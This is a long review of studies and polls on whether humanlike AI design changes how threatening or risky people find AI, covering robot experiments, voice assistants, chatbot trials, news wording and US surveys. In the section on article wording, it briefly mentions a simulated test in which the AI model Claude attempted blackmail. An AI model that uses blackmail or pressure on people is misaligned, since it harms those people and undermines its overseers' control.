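| 4 | 178 | A picture of a more humanlike robot | −0.21 |

The differences in studies 1a and 4 weren't statistically significant. In both text studies, 1a and 1b, humanlike wording made the AI seem warmer but not more competent. Similarly, people found Alex more human but no more intelligent. The humanlike pictures in study 4 made robots seem less competent.

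The large effect in study 3a isn't good evidence for humanlike design because, as Yan warns, the instructions bundled several differences together. They described the humanlike partner as more emotional, communicative, adaptable and capable, and the other as mechanical and limited. Most people would prefer a capable colleague to a limited one, human or not. The full wording of study 2's instructions is lost.

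Study 3b followed the same procedure with an article that presented a greater realistic threat. Yan had predicted that this would cancel the benefit of humanlike cues, but people were still more willing to work with the humanlike partner. The benefit was smaller than in study 3a, but not significantly. The two studies also used separate samples and questionnaires, so even a clear difference couldn't have been attributed to the article.

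In Study 4, among people one standard deviation above average in their concern for human uniqueness, those who saw the more humanlike robots were 0.72 points less willing to work with them, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw the less humanlike ones. Among people one standard deviation below average, there was no significant difference. This pattern suggests but does not establish that identity threat turns people against humanlike machines.

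But Yan asked about uniqueness last, after participants had seen the picture and said whether they would work with the robot. Disliking the picture may have led some people to report more concern about human uniqueness, or they may have reported it to justify the answer they had just given. The more humanlike robots may also have differed in realism, familiarity or eeriness. Yan says the result can't show that a perceived threat to human uniqueness caused the reaction.

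All six studies relied on what people said they would do, and no participant worked with a real AI. The records also lack 101 of the 1,229 people originally assigned to a version, and no explanation survives for why each was excluded. The text studies didn't measure threat, so they can't show whether a name like Archie makes an AI seem more threatening as well as warmer.

### From robots to chatbots

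A text chatbot has no skin, eyes or stiff movements, so it avoids much of what makes robots eerie. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) gives some reason to think appearance matters. In one study, 624 people judged decisions in moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They condemned the sacrifice more when the decision-maker was pictured as a creepy robot than as a human or a nicer-looking robot. The effect disappeared in a second study that used only a symbolic picture of a face, so an emoji or a cartoon avatar may be too unrealistic to be uncanny.

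Other findings don't depend on a machine's appearance. People felt uneasy about Gray and Wegner's supercomputer after reading a few words about it, and describing machines as autonomous was enough to increase both identity threat and realistic threat. But these reactions came from what people believed about the machine, and a chatbot's friendly wording doesn't necessarily change such beliefs. Alex's warmth, for example, made it seem more human but not significantly more conscious.

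Text may provoke identity threat even more easily than androids do. Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors, who falsely claim to belong to a group and are often treated harshly by its members. Few people will meet an android that could fool them, but anyone can mistake a chatbot for a person, as many of the Chinese truck drivers may have done. The researchers suggest that a visible mark, such as a tattoo or special clothing, could help people recognise androids, though they doubt it would remove the threat. The obvious equivalent for text is a notice that the user is talking to an AI. It would prevent deception, but a user who knows that a machine wrote a moving letter may still wonder what is special about human writers.

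The effect of superior ability is the most important result to test with chatbots. In 2016, participants had to rely on a narrator's claim that robots could beat people at mental tasks. Chatbots now match or beat people at many such tasks, and users can check this for themselves. Many people may therefore no longer be in the position of participants whose video didn't compare robots with people. If the robot results carry over, making a chatbot more humanlike would increase perceived threat more today than it would have when chatbots were less capable.

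The same results would imply that people can accept a very capable chatbot calmly as long as it seems like a machine, as they did with NAO, but this is less plausible when jobs are at stake. Robots that play tennis threaten few people's income, whereas a chatbot that writes good reports can threaten an office worker's, even if its tone is flat and impersonal. People may also change what they consider human. Ferrari and colleagues cite the argument that chess stopped seeming typically human once machines could play it, and the same could happen with writing.

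For *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, Smoła, Młoźniak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 50 people in Poland between October 2023 and January 2024. Some found humanlike machines hard to accept because the machines undermined common-sense ideas of what makes someone human. But interviewees also objected that machines can't feel or express emotions. A medical chatbot that sounds cold could therefore lose patients' goodwill, but making it sound caring could unsettle them.

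Feeling threatened doesn't always stop people from using a machine. In a doctoral dissertation on machines with humanlike mental abilities, Grundke concludes that people seem willing to tolerate some aversion if a machine is clearly useful and not completely autonomous. Usefulness was the strongest predictor of willingness to interact with the machine. It also helped explain why people felt their status was threatened, perhaps because an AI that is good enough to help with someone's job could also do much of it.

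## How contact with humanlike AI changes perceived risk

The robot studies mostly recorded reactions to pictures, videos and descriptions. People who talk to an AI product also learn what using it is like, which could calm or worry them. They could feel safer using AI themselves while still expecting it to harm society.

### Pleasant voices and security worries

A voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa carries an obvious personal risk, because its owner can't easily tell what happens to the recordings. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, published in October 2026, describes a survey of 277 users. Users who found their assistant more humanlike tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more tended to see less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it.

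Andrew Chen, whose team ran the survey, thinks people can't inspect the technology, so they assume it is safe if talking to it feels comfortable. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic. The survey results fit that explanation, since perceived humanlikeness was related to perceived risk mainly through enjoyment. The relationship also became steeper as people felt more comfortable, so the users who were most at ease saw disproportionately little risk.

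The claim "helps users disregard security risks" is stronger than these data can support, because Chen's team did not randomly assign voices to participants. The team used structural equation modelling, which estimates many links between survey answers at once, but the researchers choose the direction of each link. The effect could run the other way, since someone who doesn't worry about security may relax and enjoy the assistant more. The survey also covered only users, and the people who worry most may have decided never to own a voice assistant.

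If Chen's explanation is right, a warmer voice is good for companies but bad for users, because it may keep people using a device without changing what it records or who can access the recordings.

### A financial adviser named David

Reani, He and Bao (2026) studied a higher-stakes decision in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. They had 1,256 people, mostly in the United States, ask an AI adviser how to invest their savings. They randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of the adviser, which combined a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly or procedural writing style.

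Friendly writing made the adviser seem 0.29 points more humanlike on a seven-point scale. The photo added 0.20 points, which was borderline significant, and the name added almost nothing. People rated the fully humanlike adviser 0.57 points more humanlike than the fully machinelike one (d = 0.35).

Reani and colleagues also measured cognitive trust, which is confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which comes from its apparent warmth and goodwill. Neither differed significantly between the eight versions. Humanlike design also made no difference in the trust game with Alex.

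Trust did vary with how humanlike people rated the adviser, whichever version they had. The researchers used those ratings to model perceived risk, meaning how risky people thought it would be to follow the adviser's recommendation.

| Link | Estimate, in points | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully humanlike design → perceived humanlikeness | +0.57 | Yes |
| Design → either kind of trust | No significant difference | Yes |
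| Perceived humanlikeness → cognitive trust | +0.22 per point | No |
| Perceived humanlikeness → affective trust | +0.40 per point | No |
| Cognitive trust → perceived risk | −0.32 per point | No |
| Perceived humanlikeness → perceived risk, at the same level of cognitive trust | +0.15 per point | No |

The last four links are only correlations. Reani and colleagues analysed perceived humanlikeness because two people can use the same interface and get different impressions of it. That is reasonable, but whatever leads one person to see David as more humanlike, such as a general liking for chatbots, may also lead that person to trust David more.

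The correlations also pull in opposite directions. People who found the adviser more human trusted its competence more, and people who trusted its competence saw less risk. But among people with equal cognitive trust, those who found it more human saw more risk. Adding the two gives the overall relationship, in points of perceived risk per point of perceived humanlikeness:

0.154 − (0.218 × 0.320) = 0.084

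People who found the adviser more human saw slightly more risk overall, although Reani and colleagues emphasise that trust reduces perceived risk. Even if every link were causal, the fully humanlike design would raise perceived risk by only about 0.05 points (0.57 × 0.084) on a seven-point scale.

The balance was different for people who said they knew little about finance and people who said they knew a lot:

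| Self-rated knowledge | Link through cognitive trust | Remaining link | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.09 | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| High | −0.06 | +0.16 | +0.10 |

If these links are causal, a humanlike adviser slightly reassures novices, who are the least able to spot bad advice, and makes experts slightly more wary. The researchers suggest that experts may take friendliness as a sign of a sales pitch rather than analysis. But the evidence that knowledge changes the remaining link is borderline, and is significant in only some versions of the analysis. The full model explains only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk.

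Voice assistant users who enjoyed the product more also felt safer, but warmth didn't go with feeling safe here. In one analysis, people with more affective trust saw slightly more risk, and in another there was no significant link. The situations differ enough to explain this. Enjoying Alexa may be reason enough to stop thinking about its microphone, but few people would invest their savings because they liked the adviser.

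Earlier experiments also disagree about the direction of the effect, so a company can't assume that a human face will make its customers feel safer. Reani and colleagues describe one by Kim and McGill, in which human eyes on a gambling machine made gambling seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful. In another, by Aubel and colleagues, perceived risk at a bank went up and down as its virtual agent looked more human, in a pattern like the uncanny valley.

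### First conversations in 2023

All of these studies asked about risks to the user, not to society.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using a chatbot changes what people expect AI to do to society. The study randomly assigned 220 people to either a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or no conversation. It ran in April 2023, a good time for this test because many people had heard about ChatGPT but had barely used anything like it.

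People who had talked to the chatbot were less afraid of it and enjoyed it more. They were also less afraid of some familiar, concrete uses of AI, such as medical applications. Their fear of more abstract or speculative uses didn't fall, and they were no more hopeful about what AI could do for society. The researchers conclude that contact changes "local" feelings about a system more than "global" feelings about AI.

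That limit may matter less than it seems. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that most people worry more about immediate risks than speculative ones, and fear for their jobs more than for humanity's survival. If contact reduces concrete fears, it could affect the larger part of public concern. But contact that makes people less afraid of AI in a hospital may not make them less afraid of losing a job to it.

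The conversation also gave people a more critical and realistic view of what the chatbot could do. They may have become calmer partly because GPT-3.5 disappointed them. Someone who had read that it could replace lawyers might well have felt relieved to see it make silly mistakes. A first conversation with a model from late 2026 could have the opposite effect. In the robot studies, people found humanlike robots more threatening than mechanical ones only when they heard that robots could outperform humans.

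Two months later, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked directly about an AI takeover. For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, they recruited 402 people in the United States. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The researchers randomly assigned one group to talk to ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least 10 minutes before taking a survey, while the other group took only the survey (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Replika and Anima are companion apps designed to seem like friends.

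Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and a compulsory 10-minute conversation with a chatbot made no significant difference to their attitudes. The second result deserves some caution because it comes from *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services. The only exception it mentions is that people who had just talked to a chatbot were less interested in talking to another one. This is discouraging for companies that hope free trials will win people over, though the conversation may have temporarily satisfied participants' curiosity.

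Neither Hedrih nor OwnYourAI gives separate results for the three chatbots, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether Replika made people more or less worried than ChatGPT did. Separate results would have been weak evidence anyway. If about 200 people talked to a chatbot, each product had about 67 users, enough to reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.5 or larger. The products also differed in abilities, appearance and the kind of conversation they invited, so even a clear difference in worry could not have been attributed to humanlike design alone.

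The same survey shows why personal and societal risk need separate questions, rather than a single question about whether AI is good or bad. According to OwnYourAI, participants tended to disagree that AI could affect them personally in a negative way, with an average of 3.15 on a seven-point scale. They tended to agree that it could have a negative effect on society, with an average of 5.06, and agreed slightly more strongly that it could have a positive one.

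Lonelier participants had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Loneliness may make people more inclined to see a machine as social, but they can find a chatbot humanlike without being optimistic about AI.

*Digital Companionship* (2025) compares people who chose ChatGPT with people who chose Replika. All believed their chatbot had some positive effects on society, but more than half of the ChatGPT users also named potential harms to society, compared with about a third of the Replika users. Some worried that people who mistreat chatbots they see as women might then treat real women worse. Others worried that relying too much on a chatbot could damage people's mental health.

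These people picked their own products, so the lower alarm among companion users may not be an effect of using a companion. One of the most worried ChatGPT users was an IT professional who knew a lot about language models, and such knowledge could affect both which chatbot people choose and how many problems they can name. Someone who already distrusts AI is also unlikely to look for an AI friend.

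### Five days of friendly conversation

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied repeated conversations with a chatbot in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*. In spring 2025, they had 52 students in Singapore talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes each evening from Monday to Friday. On the first day, the students entered a standard prompt that made the chatbot friendly, then talked to it as a friend about whatever they liked. In another week, the same students wrote a journal instead. About half began with the chatbot and half with the journal.

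| Measure | After chatbot week | After journal week | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitude to AI (1–5) | 3.37 | 3.40 | −0.05 |
| Trust in AI (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.25 | 0.08 |
| Perceived safety (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.51 | −0.02 |
| Perceived empathy (0–100) | 67.8 | 51.6 | 0.74 |
| Seeming alive (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Seeming humanlike (1–5) | 3.20 | 2.98 | 0.25 |

Only the differences in perceived empathy and in seeming alive were statistically significant. A week of friendly talk made AI seem much more understanding to students but did not make them like or trust it more. The data fit "no effect" on general attitudes about six times better than an effect.

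The result for humanlikeness is less clear. The Bayes factor was inconclusive, and the difference was nearly as large as the one for seeming alive. Ho and colleagues conclude that students saw the chatbot as more alive but not more human, and suggest that people may think of chatbots as a separate kind of living thing. In a study of 52 people, finding that one difference was significant and the other wasn't is weak evidence for that idea.

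The students also answered the questions only after each week, with no baseline before the first. Those who started with the chatbot had already spent a week with it when they answered the "journal week" questions. If its effect on their attitudes lasted longer than the two days between conditions, the comparison would understate that effect. The study still found a difference in perceived empathy, so it probably would have detected a similarly large change in attitudes, but it might have missed a small one.

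The questions also don't measure societal risk. The attitude scale includes items such as "I want to use technologies that rely on AI", and on the safety scale people choose between words such as "anxious" and "relaxed". The safety items also correlated weakly with one another, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

*Attitudes towards AI counseling* avoids one of these weaknesses by measuring attitudes before and after a counselling conversation. The researchers told 55 people that their partner was an AI and another 55 that it was a human. Neither group's general attitude to AI changed significantly. This is further evidence that people can have a short but intimate conversation with a machine without changing their opinion of AI.

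### The wording of articles about AI

Critics have long argued that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead people who read about AI in the news. Hou and colleagues tested this on 815 people with no background in computer science. They ran the experiment between January and May 2026, so unlike in the experiments from 2023, the participants were already used to AI, and almost 89% had used a chatbot.

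Participants first answered questions about AI, then read seven or eight pages taken from three published articles, and then answered questions again. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The researchers edited the articles in two ways. They replaced verbs that people associate with humans, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, and they made AI something that people use instead of something that acts. This is part of one sentence about large language models in both versions:

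| Humanlike wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|
| "seem to behave in ways that established mathematical theories say they shouldn't" | "seem to exhibit patterns that challenge established mathematical theories" |

The articles on recommendation systems changed in the same way. "Smart engines" became "complex sets of algorithms", and the sentence now included the companies that used them.

After reading about language models, people rated AI's effect on society 0.13 points more positively on a five-point scale, and the increase was the same with both wordings. A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including one about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and one about a simulated test in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail. Their ratings fell by 0.40 points, and they became less confident that testing could make AI safe.

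The articles about danger differed from the others in subject, argument and language, so this comparison can't show whether humanlikeness had an effect. It does confirm that half an hour of reading can change opinions on some subjects. The same articles didn't make people more likely to expect AI to replace human workers, perhaps because they were mainly about catastrophes rather than jobs.

The answers about loss of human control need more careful reading. Everyone seems to have become less worried:

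| Articles | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Dangers of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Participants judged mild statements before reading the articles, such as that people may rely too much on AI, and stronger ones afterwards, such as that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the articles reassured people. All five groups started at about the same level, so the useful comparison is between them in the last column.

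On that comparison, the subject of the articles mattered far more than the wording. People who read about language models ended up about 0.4 points more worried than people who read about recommendation systems, while the two wordings differed by less than 0.1 points. One article on language models explains that nobody fully understands how they work, and one of the later statements was about that. Some readers may have agreed with it because they had just learned it, without becoming more afraid.

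People who read articles about dangers ended up the most worried. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers, and the result was inconclusive. That comparison probably understates the articles' effect, because the later statements were harder to agree with.

When the researchers pooled both technologies, they found moderate evidence that wording made no difference on 12 of their 13 measures. The result for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, only seven of the 13 results favoured "no effect". Loss of control was not among them, because the data fit "no effect" only 1.94 times better than an effect, which the researchers treat as inconclusive. This is unfortunate because language models are the systems people talk to, and loss of control is one of the fears that humanlike wording might plausibly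 increase.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. The first is that, before reading anything, people in the humanlike group for language models rated AI's effect on society 0.36 points more positively than people in the plain group. Hou and colleagues analysed changes from that starting point, which deals with most of the problem, but random assignment would normally make the groups more alike. The second weakness, which may explain the first, is that the researchers excluded more people from the plain group (38 out of 200) than from the humanlike group (25) for failing a reading test.

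The wording may also have been too subtle for readers to notice. Participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot before and after reading, and the researchers counted the humanlike phrases they used. For language models, there was strong evidence that the two wordings had the same effect on this count. If "thinks" and "behave" didn't affect how readers talked about a chatbot, it isn't surprising that their views of society stayed the same. People in 2026 have read such phrases so often that they may no longer notice them.

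Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies of wording with similar results. Inie and colleagues found in 2024 that humanlike descriptions of AI products didn't change people's trust overall, and Dorsch and Deroy found in 2025 that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made no overall difference to how people judged it. Both studies left open whether the effect depends on the product and the exact words. Together with the 2026 experiment, they make it unlikely that replacing "the model thinks" with "the model processes" in news articles would quickly calm the public, or that the opposite change would alarm it.

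### How much the null results rule out

The Bayes factors make it possible to work out roughly how large an effect of wording Hou and colleagues could have missed. They assumed that a real effect would typically be about half a point on the five-point scale. When the observed difference is almost exactly zero, as it was for language models and AI's effect on society, the Bayes factor for "no effect" is roughly that half point divided by the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimate:

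standard error ≈ 0.5 ÷ 6.64 ≈ 0.075 points

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 0.15 points in either direction. One session of humanlike wording could therefore have made people up to 0.15 points more negative about AI's effect on society without the experiment detecting it. A shift of that size would be well under half the effect of the alarming articles.

For the students in Singapore, the same kind of interval for the change in general attitude runs from a fall of 0.15 points to a rise of 0.10. So Ho and colleagues can rule out a large effect of a week of friendly chats on how students feel about AI, but not a small one.

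Guingrich and Graziano's experiment could more easily have missed an effect. With about 200 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.28. If half of a country's population worries about AI and the amount of worry follows a bell curve, an increase of d = 0.28 would raise the share of worried people to about 61%, and an increase of d = 0.1 would raise it to 54%. A national poll could detect the smaller increase, but the experiment had only about a one in six chance of detecting an effect that small.

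A more serious limitation is what the researchers compared:

| Study | Comparison | Exposure | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Chat or no chat | One short conversation | GPT-3.5 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chat or no chat | At least 10 minutes | ChatGPT, Replika or Anima in 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | Friendly chat or journal | Five minutes a day for five days | GPT-4o |
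| Hou and colleagues | Humanlike or plain wording | Seven or eight pages | None, only articles |

The first three experiments measured the effect of using a chatbot, and the fourth measured the effect of describing one. None of them compared how a more humanlike chatbot and a less humanlike one affected people's views about harm to society.

Comparing people who used a humanlike chatbot with people who used none can hide the effect of the humanlike design. Suppose using any chatbot makes people 0.2 points less worried because they find it useful, and a humanlike manner makes them 0.2 points more worried because the chatbot seems to rival people. The two effects would cancel out, and the experiment would show no difference in worry. The company that built the chatbot could not tell from this result that removing the humanlike manner would reduce worry by 0.2 points.

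Experiments that compare contact with a chatbot to no contact have also become less useful. In April 2023, researchers could still find people who had never used one. Now that more than a billion people use AI, such people are unusual, and many of them may have avoided chatbots on purpose. A new experiment would have to vary the kind of AI people use rather than whether they use it.

The other gap is that the studies exposed people to AI only briefly. Attitudes to AI probably rest on years of news, films and conversations, and a few minutes with a chatbot adds little to that. Small effects could build up over hundreds of chats, but they could also fade as the novelty wears off, so researchers can't estimate the effect of a year's use by multiplying the result of one session.

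Longer trials have mainly measured effects on participants' own lives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested whether a companion chatbot would help or harm people's relationships with others by having them either talk to Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. The four-week voice trial by Fang and colleagues could have tested whether a more expressive product makes people more worried about society, but its four main outcomes were about users' social lives and their dependence on AI.

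*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) is closer to the experiment this question needs. Its researchers studied how a chatbot's effects depend on how strongly it seeks a relationship with the user and on whether people meet it once or repeatedly. They asked participants how conscious AI assistants seem and, separately, whether they think AI assistants are conscious. In the single-session study, they asked a month later, so any passing impression had time to fade.

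Those questions cover what AI is but not what it might do to jobs or human control. Adding a few items on each would cost little, because the trials already randomly assign people to more or less humanlike systems and have them talk to those systems for weeks. Researchers would need to ask the same items before the first session and after the last one.

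## What opinion polls show

Pollsters routinely ask about concerns that the chatbot trials left out, such as whether AI will take jobs or harm society. Americans' answers have become more pessimistic since 2021. But pollsters can't randomly assign warmer chatbots to half the public, and their main questions don't mention how human AI seems, so any link between public worry and humanlike design has to be inferred indirectly.

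### How worried Americans are

In late September 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought too slowly, and roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports these results from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

The same month, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in all. People can easily be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen even if they think it very unlikely, so the 38% who were very concerned are a better measure of alarm than the 73%. The question also suggests the idea of extinction to respondents, much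 as a rating scale can suggest that a chatbot is conscious.

Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% of respondents, and AI agents for 33%. A humanlike manner could plausibly make a chatbot seem like a being with its own aims, but it has no obvious connection to the fear that criminals or governments will misuse AI. Humanlike design may therefore do little to increase most of the public's concern.

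Americans expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact over the next 20 years, and Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report the answers:

| Expected impact on | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| Them personally | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

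The second row only approximates perceived personal risk, because someone who never uses a chatbot could still lose a job to one. Another question in the survey comes closer, and it shows that Americans worry about risks to themselves, at least when a pollster names one. Asked about the increased use of AI, 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make it more secure.

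### How wording changes the answers

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys that recruited people at random. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answers offered. Many people choose a middle answer when there is one. In surveys by both Pew and Gallup, only 9% chose the positive answer.

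Two questions about people's own lives show how much this matters. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, far above the 31% in Pew's survey who expected a negative personal impact. But Quinnipiac reports only two answers, more harm or more good, plus people who gave no opinion. Pew also let people answer "equally" or "not sure", and 46% did. Counting only people who took a side makes the two results much more alike:

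Quinnipiac: 53 ÷ (53 + 34) = 61% negative

Pew: 31 ÷ (31 + 23) = 57% negative

The gap shrinks from 22 points to about 4. Comparing only the two headline figures would make it seem that personal worry had risen sharply between February and September.

Answers about how fast AI should be developed also depend on the options offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four choices for what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. If a poll offered only "stop" or "continue", people who wanted a slowdown would have to choose one of those instead.

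Pew's best-known and longest-running question on AI asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The answers measure the balance between the two feelings, so a person who is mildly uneasy and not at all excited gives the same answer as a person who is terrified. The share who are "more concerned" can therefore rise because people have become less excited about AI, even if no one has become more afraid.

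### Worry and use since 2021

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's results for this question since 2021. The last column adds the share of adults in Pew's surveys who reported using ChatGPT.

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
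| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Pew changed the wording of its questions over time. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. Until 2025 it asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, and in 2026 it asked which chatbots they use. The 2026 question may leave out people who tried ChatGPT once and stopped. If so, the number of people who had tried it grew faster than the table shows.

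Nearly all the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming famous. First-hand experience is unlikely to explain most of it, because only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by 2023. Concern also rose by 16 points among people aged 50 and over, compared with 13 points among those under 30, even though older people use ChatGPT much less. Even in 2026, only 28% of those aged 50 and over used it, compared with 57% of younger adults. Many of the newly concerned people must have been reacting to what they heard about AI. This may have been that it sounded remarkably human, but it may equally have been that it could write essays or take their jobs.

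Since 2023, ChatGPT use has more than doubled while concern has stayed flat, but using ChatGPT could still affect how worried people are. Suppose it makes them 10 points less likely to be more concerned than excited. The share of users rose by 26 points from 2023 to 2026, so the national figure would have fallen by only 2.6 points (26 × 0.10). The 2026 survey's margin of error was 1.8 points, and the margin for a change between two surveys is wider, so a fall of that size would be hard to distinguish from noise.

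The steady poll results are better evidence about large effects of humanlike design than about small ones. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language roughly doubled between mid-2024 and late 2025. Over about the same period, Pew's figure for concern went from 51% to 50% to 52%. If the change in ChatGPT's language strongly alarmed the public, something else must have reduced concern by about as much.

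Adults under 30 are an exception, as their concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes to AI became less positive in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Young people use chatbots a lot, so long exposure to humanlike AI may have put them off. But they are also starting their careers, and their expectations about jobs changed sharply over the same two years.

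### Users and non-users

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults whether they expected AI's impact to be positive or negative, and split the answers by how much people used AI:

| Group | Positive | Negative | Very negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 11% | 46% | 35% | 23% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% | 23% | 8% |
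| Heavy users | 23% | 34% | 16% | 5% |

Light users were as likely as non-users to expect a negative impact, but less likely to hold the most extreme view. Heavy users were less negative, but more of them still expected a negative impact than a positive one. Only 195 respondents were non-users, so their figures have a margin of error of at least 7 points.

Gallup also found that, across 37 countries, people who used AI more tended to trust it more and feel better about it (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the survey, told Gault that "the biggest unanswered question is causality".

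There is some evidence that worry keeps people from using chatbots. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans why they didn't use them, common reasons included concerns about personal risks (privacy and accuracy) and lack of interest. A friendlier voice may neither reassure nor alarm people who aren't interested in chatbots.

Comparing users of different products bears more directly on the effects of humanlike design. *Digital Companionship* surveyed 101 people who used ChatGPT and 101 who used Replika, all for more than three hours a week. The Replika users generally viewed AI more positively, while the ChatGPT users were more cautious. If designing a product to be a friend made its users more alarmed, one would expect the Replika users to be the more cautious group.

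However, the Replika users were about seven and a half years older on average, and they had chosen an AI companion. People also use the two products in more similar ways than the marketing suggests. Some used Replika for help with writing, and others confided in ChatGPT. Users of both liked humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance, but they also liked qualities no human friend could match, such as constant availability and endless tolerance. Even if Replika makes its users more positive about AI, it isn't clear that its humanlike qualities are the reason.

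Companion users are also too few to have much effect on a national poll. In Pew's February survey, 4% of adults said they used chatbots for companionship. If that use made one in ten of them stop worrying, the national share of worried adults would fall by 0.4 percentage points.

None of these polls settles whether people want AI to sound human. In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, most people wanted a more humanlike system, but they answered just after using a chatbot, so the result leaves out people who avoid chatbots. A national poll could survey users and non-users separately, and it would need separate questions about smooth conversation and talk of feelings. If non-users objected much more than users, a warmer product could please a company's customers while making the rest of the public uneasy.

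### Perceived minds and mental images

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is more directly about how human AI seems. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three rounds, which included 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023. The paper defines sentience as the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. In 2023, one in five respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years.

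In 2023, 69% of respondents also supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. These results are more than three years old, and support for the second ban may depend on the choices offered. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, only 30% chose a temporary stop, which sounds milder than a ban, when they could choose a slowdown instead.

Between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to see more of a mind in AI and felt more threatened by it. This is only weak evidence that seeming to have a mind makes a machine alarming. Anthis and colleagues surveyed different people in each round, so they couldn't check whether those who began to see a mind in AI were the same ones who began to feel threatened. News between the rounds could also have increased both perceptions without either causing the other. In 2022 a Google engineer publicly argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was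 sentient, and ChatGPT came out a few months later. In March 2023, prominent researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI.

Seeing a mind in AI can lead to sympathy as well as fear. Moral concern for AI rose over the same two years, and in 2023, 38% of people supported legal rights for sentient AI. That figure and the 69% who would ban sentient AI add up to more than 100%, so some people presumably hold both views. They may oppose building a machine that can suffer because they worry about harm to the machine rather than to society. Answers to a poll question about a ban alone don't show which of these worries people have.

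The AIMS questions may also make people think of something other than a chatbot, since one statement in the survey was about "sentient robots/AIs". Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked which technology first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, and only 8% of people mentioned robots or science fiction. A person who pictures a film robot when answering one survey and ChatGPT when answering another could seem to have changed their mind about AI.

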